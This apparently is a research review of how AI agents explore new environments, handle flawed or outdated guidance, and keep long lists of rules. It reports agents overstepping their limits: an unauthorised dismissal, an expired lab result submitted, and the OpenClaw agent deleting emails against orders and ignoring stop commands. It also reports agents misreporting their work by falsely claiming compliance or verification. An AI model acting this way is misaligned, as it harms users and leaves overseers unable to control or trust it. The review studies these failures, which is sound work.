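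Lessons about checking could also do harm. In some of the tasks that agents failed only when they had the lessons, Kim and colleagues found that the agents had run their own superficial checks, assumed their work was correct when those checks passed, and missed part of the specification that the benchmark tested.

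## Exploring an unfamiliar environment with good and bad guidance

Lessons from earlier tasks don't show an agent where things are in a place it has never seen, or which of its habits will fail there. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mistake in new environments called premature exploitation, in which the agent acts on what it learned in training before it has looked around.

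In one simulated kitchen, an agent had to cool a mug with the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. It searched the cabinets and drawers, found the mug late, and then tried to cool it without first going to the fridge. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the command until it had used up its 100 steps. A second agent, which had notes from exploring beforehand, carried the mug to the fridge and finished in seven steps.

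### Measuring how much an agent has seen

Ye and colleagues call their measure exploration checkpoint coverage, or ECC. A program reads the simulation's internal data and lists the locations, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover. These are the checkpoints, and the agent's score is the share it finds:

ECC = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

A room counts once the agent receives its description, an object counts once it appears in response to something the agent does, and an action counts once the agent performs it successfully. An agent that finds 10 of a kitchen's 40 checkpoints has 25% coverage. The program checks for these by matching text, so no model has to judge the exploration.

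The measure requires a complete list of what there is to find, which exists for a simulation but not for a hospital or a market. It also gives every checkpoint equal weight, so an agent could score 90% and still miss the one fact its task depends on.

In the explore-then-act procedure, the agent first spends a fixed number of steps in the environment without knowing what its task will be. It then writes a summary of what it found, which goes into the prompt of the agent that receives the task.

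### What an instruction to explore achieved

The exploration prompt is about a page long. Its instructions to the agent were to try every available action, track which actions it could reverse, and not skip anything because it "seems obvious". If an observation contradicted an expectation, the agent had to "always trust the observation".

Five models without special training followed this prompt for up to 100 steps in three text simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and crafting with hidden recipes (TextCraft). One small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks using the notes from each of the five, so that only the quality of the notes varied.

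| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

The small models often went in circles or stopped early, and their notes didn't help. The losses are small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything with the same prompt, so the instruction can work if the model is already able to carry it out. That model dates from November 2025, and the small models' results are a poor guide to what current models do. Because every model got the same prompt, the experiment can't show which parts of the wording mattered.

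Brief exploration may be worse than none. In a separate test, notes from only ten steps of exploration lowered the success rate, regardless of which of two explorers wrote them.

### What training to explore added

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model only for completing tasks, made exploration worse. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. When told to explore a bedroom, one agent trained this way looked around once and declared itself done. Its summary consisted of general knowledge about households and a remark that it needed to explore the environment to learn more.

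Ye and colleagues then alternated task practice with exploration, using five task attempts for every exploration. Completing a task earned the usual reward, and each exploration earned its coverage score. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate over the three simulations.

| Training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
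| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from practising the tasks. Adding exploration to the training raised the success rate by 3.3 points even when the agent went straight to the task, and exploring first added another 2.3 points. The gain from exploring first is modest. In ALFWorld it was 2.2 points, the difference between two success rates that each have a stated uncertainty of just over one point.

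Exploration training also changed what agents did after a mistake. In failed runs, agents with only task training repeated earlier actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents with both task and exploration training repeated earlier actions 24.9% of the time and had a recovery rate of 20.1%. This probably explains why exploration training helped even agents that had no exploration phase.

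Someone who writes instructions for a commercial model usually can't retrain it, so the useful result for them is the first one, that asking a model to explore helps only if it explores well.

### Turning exploration into notes

Cai and colleagues' exploration procedure, which marked missing facts as "Unknown", left less to the agent's own judgement. They called the problem of collecting reusable facts about one environment "instance-level context learning". Their method, AutoContext, writes the facts into a document that any later agent can use. It runs a loop with three roles. A planner picks a gap in the notes, such as an unknown room east of a corridor. An actor goes there and finds, for example, a bathroom. An extractor then proposes changes to the notes and accepts each one only after checking it against the record of what happened.

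A language model makes the comparison, so this is a self-audit. But checking each statement against a record of observations is easier than deciding whether a proof or a plan is right.

These notes raised a simple agent's success rate in the cooking game from 37% to 95%. When the harness explored at random instead of planning, the rate was 40%. Removing the extractor's fixed format and checks lowered it from 95% to 81%. The extractor mattered most in ALFWorld, where much of what an agent sees is irrelevant, and removing it cut the success rate from 98.5% to 81.8%. Cai and colleagues removed the format and the checks together, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from unchecked facts.

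Which facts helped most also depended on the environment. With minimal instructions, a list of object locations raised the success rate in the cooking game from 22.7% to 82.7%, while rules about how actions worked raised it only to 25.3%. In Crafter, a survival game in which players have to build tools in the right order, the rules helped more than the list.

Exploring one house in the cooking game took 418 steps on average. The notes shortened a successful run from about 61 steps to 43, so they save as many steps as the exploration took after roughly 23 tasks in the same house. The higher success rate may justify the exploration much sooner. The procedure returns to earlier points by replaying its moves or restoring a saved state, which would not be possible in a negotiation with a supplier.

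An agent can also explore by trying different strategies. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), a model in training writes down a strategy and then chooses actions to fit it. Varying the strategy leads to different outcomes, while varying only the actions may just make the model tap the same button in different places. OpenAI asked for different kinds of approach in its cycle double cover prompt for a similar reason.

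Gathering information before acting can rule out later options, as when a laboratory test uses up the only sample. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once, but cannot change anything it has read about. Four of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the record that trapped them in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. Adding one sentence of warning to the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating the warning on every record prevented most, except with GPT-4o mini.

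Agents can also finish exploring with false beliefs. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examines people and models playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the players must discover. In 119 successful runs, the models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. The other 142 did not stop the models from winning but could mislead a later agent that read them in a summary.

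### Guidance with deliberate mistakes

People's instructions also contain mistakes. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes some in its benchmark, MIRAGE, which gives an agent a clear, correct goal and guidance that may be faulty. Every task remains solvable, and the environment contains clues that something is wrong.

Three of the four kinds of task take place in simulations. In navigation, the agent has to reach a destination in a village of 12 by 12 tiles but can see only the 3 by 3 tiles around it. In cooking, it collects ingredients from a store, a farm and several harbours, then prepares dishes exactly as ordered. In a dungeon game, it gathers materials, crafts a weapon and fights a final opponent. The fourth kind has 450 tasks on working copies of websites: a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and the code-hosting service GitLab.

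Fu and colleagues introduced four kinds of defect. Incomplete guidance leaves out something, such as a step or where to find an ingredient. Underspecified guidance is vague or runs several steps together. Incorrect guidance contains a false detail, such as a recipe that produces no weapon. Misaligned guidance would have been right before the environment changed, for example before roadworks blocked the route.

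The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1 mini in the simulations and GPT-4o on the websites. It gives both figures where Fu and colleagues tested two kinds of vague web guidance.

| | Correct | Incomplete | Underspecified | Incorrect | Misaligned | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 85% | – | – | 72% | 65% | 30% |
| Cooking | 98% | 96% | 94% | – | 91% | – |
| Dungeon game | 70% | 48% | 52% | 12% | 42% | 16% |
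| Forum | 87% | 37% | 35% and 41% | 56% | 35% | 11% |
| Shop | 62% | 39% | 44% and 43% | 54% | 37% | 32% |
| Shop administration | 44% | 19% | 24% and 19% | 36% | 19% | 15% |
| GitLab | 57% | 36% | 39% and 35% | 41% | 30% | 26% |

Leaving a single step out of the forum guidance lowered performance by 50 points. The web figures for misaligned guidance, unlike the others, measure how agents cope with slow websites, because the guidance there was still correct and the pages only updated a few steps late.

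Flawed guidance was better than none on every website, though sometimes by only a few points. In navigation, it could be worse than none. GPT-4o mini reached its destination in 19% of tasks with incorrect directions, compared with 32% without directions. Fu and colleagues also found that forum guidance with half of its steps missing was sometimes worse than no guidance.

All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are out of date. The three other models tested in the simulations, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-235B, also did worse with most kinds of flawed guidance than with correct guidance. Five volunteers tried some of the tasks too, and their success rate in navigation fell from 96% with correct directions to 72% with incorrect ones. The volunteers' results in cooking and the dungeon game support Fu and colleagues' claim that humans are generally robust to imperfect guidance,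 but the navigation results do not.

The wrong recipe in the dungeon game did the most damage, although the agent could enter a command at any time to list all the valid recipes. GPT-4.1 mini won only 12% of games with the wrong recipe, against 70% with the right one. Letting it reflect on its failures and try up to three times left the rate at 12%. Fu and colleagues don't report how often the agents used the command, but evidently having it available doesn't help unless the agent runs it and acts on the result.

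### The corn in the store

In one cooking run, the agent should have acted on what it saw instead of following the guidance. It needed corn for a dish and went to the farm to harvest crops, as the guidance directed. The tomatoes there were ripe, but the corn needed a few more days. The agent then went to the store and saw raw corn in stock, but didn't buy any because the corn was "needed from the farm instead of the store according to the guide". It continued with the ingredients it had and planned to wait for the corn to ripen.

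The agent first had reason to doubt the guidance at the farm, where it saw that it could not harvest corn. Waiting might still have been sensible then, since it didn't know of another source. But once it saw corn for sale in the store, it should have bought it. The recipe required corn, and the farm was only where the writer expected the agent to find it. Buying the corn would have satisfied the recipe while departing from a part of the guidance that the agent already knew was wrong.

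In this run the agent noticed the problem but failed to recover. In navigation, agents more often failed to notice that directions were incorrect. A related failure came from directions written in summer, which told an agent to turn left at a group of green firs and red bushes. The agent's task description said it was travelling in winter. It reached the right spot, remarked that the firs and bushes were covered in snow, and walked on to look for the green and red ones. Other runs failed because the agent made ordinary mistakes in carrying out a plan or did not follow correct guidance.

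Agents often have the evidence they need in longer tasks too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through failed runs. In 68 of those runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before its effects became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

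### How finely to divide the steps

Detailed guidance helps most when it is right and can do the most harm when it is wrong. MIRAGE's navigation tasks used three kinds of directions, which gave the exact number of tiles to walk, the intersections at which to turn, or the landmarks at each turn. Qwen3-235B succeeded 97% of the time with exact counts, compared with 27% with intersections and 50% with landmarks. When roadworks blocked the route, its success rate fell to 10% with exact counts, compared with 19% with intersections and 16% with landmarks. With no directions, it succeeded 32% of the time, but on maps without roadworks.

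GPT-4.1 mini did much better, and even with roadworks, exact counts remained its best directions, at 82%. A writer who isn't sure the route is still open therefore has to consider how well the model recovers from surprises.

*Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, a benchmark by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), more systematically varies how finely instructions divide a task. It contains 20 simulated household tasks, each with instructions at several levels of detail. A coarse instruction might state only the goal, such as clean shoes. A fine one covers a single action, such as soaking a rag that the agent is already holding.

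Word count measures this difference poorly, because the average instruction had between 33 and 42 words at every level. Huang and colleagues found that width predicted success more consistently. Width is the largest number of facts that an agent has to track at once while it carries out an instruction. Walking to the rag has a width of 1, because the agent has to track only its distance from the rag. Soaking the rag has a width of 3, because the agent must be at the sink, hold the rag and have the tap running. Cleaning a second shoe raises the width to 4, because the agent must hold the rag, keep it wet, approach the shoe and keep the first shoe clean. Cleaning *k* shoes under one instruction has a width of *k* + 2.

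Models trained and tested at the same level of detail did well with fine instructions, worst with medium ones, and better again with coarse ones, although one would expect success to fall steadily as width rises. The improvement with coarse instructions seems to come from models that had apparently learned to act mainly on what they saw rather than on the text. When Huang and colleagues removed the instructions, success fell by only 20.0 points for models trained on coarse instructions, compared with 36.3 for those trained on fine ones.

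Training on one level of detail also made models fragile. Models trained only on fine instructions succeeded in 34.9% of tests at width 0, where at most one action is needed, and 1.0% at width 3. Models trained on a mixture made up mostly of fine instructions succeeded in 50.2% and 34.3%, respectively. No mixture produced any success at width 4.

These models were trained to turn images into movements, and a program that could see the simulation's true state gave them a suitable instruction at every step. A person writing a prompt has neither advantage. The result still suggests that it is reasonable to split an agent's step when carrying it out means keeping track of many things at once, without worrying much about the number of words. MIRAGE's web tasks are consistent with this, since GPT-4o did much worse when several steps on a page were merged into one sentence.

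### Trusting guidance and doubting it

An agent has to trust its guidance but correct it when the environment shows that it is wrong. An agent that checks every instruction gains little from having guidance, but it has to check some of them to avoid repeating the writer's mistakes.

Warning the agent doesn't resolve this. Fu and colleagues told some agents what sort of flaw to expect and showed them an example of recovering from one. In cooking tasks where ingredients were missing from the kitchen, this raised success from 48% to 60%. When the guidance was perfect, it lowered success from 65% to 58% because the agents second-guessed correct instructions. If those two changes held generally, the warning would raise average success only when more than about 37% of the guidance had this flaw. In navigation tasks, the warning didn't help in any of the conditions tested.

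Asking a person worked better when the request itself was ambiguous. Agents succeeded 37% of the time when a customer asked for sushi without specifying which of several recipes they wanted. Giving the agents an example of asking the customer to clarify raised this to 54%.

Current agents still tend to follow written instructions when the code contradicts them. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small programming projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature. Their choices matched the file 90.1% of the time and the code 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs and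 broke existing tests in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower. This ranking stops text hidden in a web page from taking control of an agent, but it also means that an outdated instruction file can outrank the code it describes.

Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report every conflict, reversed the result. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. However, Xu and Wu had decided in advance that the file was the outdated source. A real team may write a new convention into its file because it wants to move away from the old code, and then the same sentence would lead agents to follow the wrong source. The writer therefore has to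 know which source is likely to be out of date.

They also suggest distinguishing rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, so nothing in the code can show it to be false, but an agent can check a description, such as a statement about which convention the project uses. In the cooking example, the recipe was a rule and the location of the corn was a description. A writer can mark which statements are requirements and which are expectations that an observation may overrule.

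A wrong instruction for checking the work is especially risky. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects in 732 runs. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of the 80 runs with that line. The command found no tests, but the agents often shortened its output with a second command, and the computer reported that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the repair therefore appeared to succeed without testing anything.

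The agents usually noticed the message that no tests had run, searched for the right folder and tested the repair properly. They could recover this way because the real tests still existed. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, though Sonnet made about two extra tool calls because of the outdated line. Sonnet needed just as many calls when the line was deleted, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting the line removed the extra work, but no agent did that, so the next one to open the project would find the same wrong command.

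## How many written rules an agent keeps

The experiments with outdated instruction files gave each agent only one or a few wrong lines. A real system prompt or company handbook can contain hundreds of rules, and an agent may miss some of them even when every rule is correct. Researchers call a single checkable requirement, such as "save all files in this folder", a constraint. Current models usually follow most of the constraints in a long document, but they seldom complete a long task without breaking any.

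### Office work under a long handbook

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested agents on routine office work at fictional companies. Experts wrote ten company handbooks, and the researchers changed the rules for each of 65 tasks so that an agent couldn't rely on a policy it had seen before. The handbooks ran from 20 to 124 pages, but the requests were short, such as handling the day's unread email according to the handbook.

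In one task, the agent had to schedule three exit interviews for departing employees. It had to combine a 41-page procedure, changes its author had sent by email, the employees' requests, and a calendar that already held 283 events. A program then checked that the agent had added the three correct interviews and changed nothing else.

Each task had about 13 criteria, and a run passed only if it met all of them. Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, passing 36.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5%, and 22 of the 30 configurations tested passed less than 16%. These results are from July 2026. The best score a month earlier was 21.9%, so newer models may well do better.

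Many failed runs missed only one criterion. Allowing one failed criterion raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an important safeguard, such as an approval or a mandatory hold.

One handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one run it searched for the required authorisation, found none, and went ahead. In another task, the handbook prohibited sending an insurer any lab result more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a case whose result was one day too old without opening the file, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure.

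In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken. An agent's own report is therefore poor evidence that it followed its instructions.

### Instructions from real agents

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, May 2025) began this line of testing. Earlier tests had mostly used short, artificial instructions. Qi's team collected the system prompts of 50 working agents, including the coding tool Cursor, and combined them with realistic user requests. The resulting 707 instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. One required a coding agent to call a supplied function at most once and to complete only the first objective of any task that had several.

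The researchers scored the responses in two ways. The constraint success rate is the share of individual constraints the model satisfied. The instruction success rate is the share of instructions for which it satisfied every constraint. A response that satisfies 11 of 12 constraints gets credit for those 11 in the first score but counts as a failure in the second. Programs checked the simpler constraints, and GPT-4o judged those that needed interpretation.

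The best model on individual constraints, o1-mini, satisfied 59.8% of them, and no model followed more than 27.2% of the instructions perfectly. These scores are now out of date, and the differences between types of constraint are more useful. The same model did best on constraints shown through an example in the prompt (80.8%), followed by constraints stated plainly (59.8%), rules about tools (43.2%), and rules that applied only under some condition (37.5%).

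A model may break a conditional rule because it misjudges whether the condition holds, or it may break the rule despite knowing that it applies. To separate these causes, Qi and colleagues took conditional rules that models had broken and removed the conditions, so that the rules always applied. The models then followed more than 30% of them, which suggests that they had misjudged the condition in those cases. Most of the tool errors were also mistakes about whether to use a tool, with models using a forbidden one or leaving out a required one.

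### Why a few misses spoil most runs

Misses add up over many rules, just as errors do over many steps. If an agent keeps each of 100 rules 99% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance that it keeps all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it keeps each rule 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%. To keep every rule in half of its runs, the agent would have to keep each one about 99.3% of the time.

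The assumption that misses are independent greatly affects the estimated share of perfect runs. An agent with 100 rules that missed exactly one in every run would keep 99% of its rules and never have a perfect run. If it instead missed ten rules in one run out of ten and none in the others, it would still keep 99% of its rules, but 90% of its runs would be perfect.

Misses seem to cluster in the realistic tests. The AgentIF instructions averaged 11.9 constraints each, and o1-mini met 59.8% of constraints. If its misses were independent, it would have followed only 0.2% of the instructions perfectly, but it followed 26.9%. Part of this gap arises because some instructions were much shorter or easier than others. The handbook results also suggest clustering. If misses were independent, a model with a strict score of about 22% would have at most one miss in roughly 57% of its runs. Claude Opus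 4.8 did so in about 46% of runs and GPT-5.5 in about 32%, so runs that went wrong tended to go wrong in several places.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured this clustering directly and found much less of it. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, and a program checked whether they met each one. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always fail together. The average was 0.067. The main exceptions were constraints that depended on the same feature of the text. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule that relied on the sentence count.

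Vasileva's rules were mostly unrelated requirements about wording and layout, but the rules in a working procedure often depend on one another. An agent that mistakes a junior analyst for the finance controller, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in one handbook task, may break every approval rule that involves that person. The 37% figure is therefore only a rough guide for a long procedure, where the true share of perfect runs could be much higher.

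### Five hundred words in a report

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested far more rules by making each one very simple. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of 10 to 500 specified words, and a program counted how many appeared. At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

Accuracy declined in three ways as the list grew. The strongest reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then began to drop. Others, such as GPT-4.1, declined steadily. Weaker models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, fell steeply from the start and levelled off at 7% to 15%.

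Jaroslawicz and colleagues also compared error rates in the first and last thirds of each list. The rates differed little for short lists. When lists had around 150 to 200 words, models were clearly more likely to miss words in the last third. Beyond 300 words, the difference shrank again because the models were missing words throughout the list. When they failed, they mostly left a word out instead of using the wrong form of it.

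This limit is now much higher. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 had fallen to about half at that length.

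Yet GPT-5.5 passed only 21.5% of the handbook tasks, which have about 13 criteria each. A rule to include a word is unusually easy to follow because it always applies, seldom conflicts with another rule, and can be satisfied almost anywhere in the text. A handbook rule may apply to only one email in twenty, and the agent first has to recognise which one. Arize acknowledges that the word test doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

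### Number and length

Models have trouble keeping a much smaller number of rules when the rules are more varied. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules concerned structure, such as an exact closing sentence, and the others named words to include or avoid. The table shows how often each model kept every rule.

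| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Having more rules to break explains only part of this decline. If Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as it followed each of 10, and its misses had been independent, about 77% of its essays would have followed all 40 rules, but only 24% did. Adding rules apparently made the model less reliable on each rule, even though most of the added rules were easier than the five structural ones.

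Rules that don't apply to the task can also do harm. In *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) took 3,200 items from real instruction files and had a model turn most of them into rules about the words in a response. Many applied only to one kind of text, such as an email. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept the same relevant rules 91% of the time when the file held 40 items and 5% of the time when it held all 3,200. In total, it kept about 4 rules per response with the full file, compared with 24 when the file held 200 items.

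A new rule can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose an agent follows 90% of 40 equally valuable rules, or 36 of them. If adding ten more rules lowers its reliability to 70%, it follows only 35 of 50. This is most likely in very large files. According to Liu and colleagues, two studies of real configuration files found no such loss within the modest range of sizes they tested. But people tend to add to these files without deleting much, and a study of 1,867 repositories found that the files more than doubled in size over their lifetime.

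Deleting the rules an agent ignores isn't a safe remedy. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule's usefulness is separate from how often the agent follows it, so an often-ignored rule may be very useful when the agent does follow it.

The length of the text itself probably matters less. In AgentIF, models almost never followed instructions of more than 6,000 words perfectly, but longer instructions usually also contain more constraints. In a second experiment by Eliav, models looked up invented facts in texts of up to about 64,000 tokens and answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly. Most of the handbooks were shorter than that. The agents that failed the handbook tasks had also found and quoted the documents, so their main difficulty was probably applying the rules at the right moment.

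### Order, placement and repetition

Writers often put their most important rules first. The results of Jaroslawicz and colleagues support this for lists of 150 to 200 words, but Vasileva shuffled up to 12 constraints and found that their position made almost no difference. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues found large changes when they reordered the same constraints. Kutomanov (2026), who reviews this literature in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that the models in *Order Matters* did best when the hardest constraints came first.

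Whether rules work better in the system prompt or the user's message depends on the model. With 160 rules, Eliav found that moving them into the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. It made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) reports that a second copy of an instruction added little to the effect of the first, and that putting the instruction last had no general benefit.

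An agent also has to read the rules before it can follow them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. This effect is much larger than any from rearranging rules the model has already read.

### Conflicting rules

When two rules can't both be satisfied, models choose between them fairly consistently. Vasileva wrote 444 impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". In this conflict, models kept the required word 73% of the time and never kept the ban. When a ban on digits conflicted with a request for numbers that added up to a given total, the models kept the ban 91% of the time and never satisfied the request. These preferences were the same across all 15 models, but there is no reason to expect them to match what a writer considers important.

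Removing a conflict between rules is safer than stating which rule takes priority, because that statement is one more rule the model has to follow. About a quarter of the AgentIF instructions contained a rule about other rules. Of these rules, models generally did worst on those that required them to follow one constraint and ignore the others, possibly because the constraints they were supposed to ignore were still in the prompt.

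The dismissal ordered by the vice president involved a different kind of conflict, between a standing rule and a newer request. GPT-5.5 acted on the request even though the rule clearly took priority under the handbook.

### Rules that fade during a long run

An agent can follow a rule at first and break it later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models debugged a computer system over many turns, with eight rules about the format of their replies. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B kept nearly all of its rules throughout.

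Bans aren't necessarily hard to follow. In Vasileva's single responses, avoiding a forbidden word was among the rules least affected by adding others. The difference in longer conversations may come from the model's own earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number is an example for the model to copy in the next one, and so is each reply with a banned bulleted list. This explanation is untested here, but it would fit the strong effect of examples in AgentIF.

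Kutomanov describes another test, in which compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns of 50-turn conversations. With several constraints at once, it fell by more than 38%. The evidence from coding agents is weaker. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports on 1,650 Claude Code sessions run by a researcher named McMillan, in which the agent became less likely to comply as it wrote more functions. McMillan treated this result as exploratory.

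Repeating a rule may help more when it first appeared much earlier in the conversation. In an older test that Kutomanov reviews, requirements accumulated over as many as 20 turns, and repeating all of them at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points. A harness could do this automatically, for instance by restating the approval rules just before an agent sends a payment.

### Rules that an agent can check as it acts

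Some rules are easy to check when the model acts. To avoid a forbidden word, it only needs to recognise the word before writing it. Keeping to an exact number of characters is harder because the model has to count as it writes. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given a single rule, included a required keyword 98% of the time but hit an exact character count only 62% of the time.

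The gap widens as the number of rules grows. Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for rules that models often nearly satisfied, such as keeping every word within a certain length. The models evidently interpreted these rules correctly but couldn't apply them consistently through the whole response.

Telling a model to plan or check its work did little to solve this. In Vasileva's tests, planning brought no consistent benefit. Asking the model to check and revise its response raised the share of perfect responses by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. Generating five responses and counting the prompt as a success if any was perfect raised the share by 22 to 24 points at most. If the five attempts had been independent, the gain would have been more than 50 points, so the models tended to fail on the same prompts each time. This method also needs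 a program to identify the perfect response.

Where a program outside the model can check a rule, it works better than the written instruction alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into such programs. Compliance was 88.3% with the programs and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. Panavas and colleagues likewise recommend that companies build their most important controls into the harness, so that an agent can't, for example, submit an expired lab result. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), McMillan's own paper, warns that without such tools a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

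### Keeping a rule and following advice

Almost all of these tests use rules that a program or a judge can mark as kept or broken. Long instructions for unfamiliar fields also contain advice, such as "explore widely" or "be sceptical of your first idea". No single action satisfies such advice, and an agent can follow it to varying degrees.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a rare direct comparison, examines two versions of a conversational agent for reflection. Their prompts combined countable rules, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, with rules about manner. The agents' behaviour changed when the countable rules changed. But the second version still praised users in 52% of its turns, despite a strongly worded instruction not to be overly agreeable. The first version, which had a milder warning, praised users in 84% of its turns. The stronger wording may have helped, although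 the two versions also had different users. An instruction to challenge users had no effect.

Using another model to judge compliance can overstate it. Kutomanov reports that in one test with ten instructions a program could check, a judge model accepted 65.7% of responses as fully compliant, while a program accepted 21.3%. Researchers can't correct a judge model's overestimate this way for advice that a program can't check.

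A writer can turn some advice into a checkable rule. For example, "explore widely" might become a requirement to write down five approaches before developing any of them. A program can count the entries, but the model still has to judge whether they differ, as it did under OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt. So an agent might pass every handbook task and still settle on the first plausible approach to an open problem.

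## Cases in which agents lost or overrode their instructions

The agents in the handbook tests mostly overlooked one rule among many, but other agents have broken the instruction that mattered most to the person who gave it. In some of these cases, the instruction was no longer in the agent's context window. In others it was still there, but another goal outweighed it, usually finishing the task. Putting a lost instruction back may be enough to fix the first problem, but repeating the instruction may do nothing for the second.

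### An inbox and a missing instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email. Willison reproduces her posts about it. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting anyway, and a note in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that was not on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, the last time writing "STOP OPENCLAW". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by killing all the processes there. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta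 AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

Yue blamed context compaction, saying the instruction was lost when the harness summarised the conversation. The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to fill the context window. Her explanation is plausible, though it is her own diagnosis, and her screenshot shows the agent's commands but not the summary.

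Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent while it was deleting. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its turn, in which case the model never received them. Or the model may have received them and kept deleting, which would be a different and more worrying failure.

The test was falsely reassuring because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Small trials can't reveal this problem. The rule would have been safer in an instruction file that the harness reloads after compaction.

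An instruction can also lose influence gradually during a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their instructions for longer.

### A database deleted during a freeze

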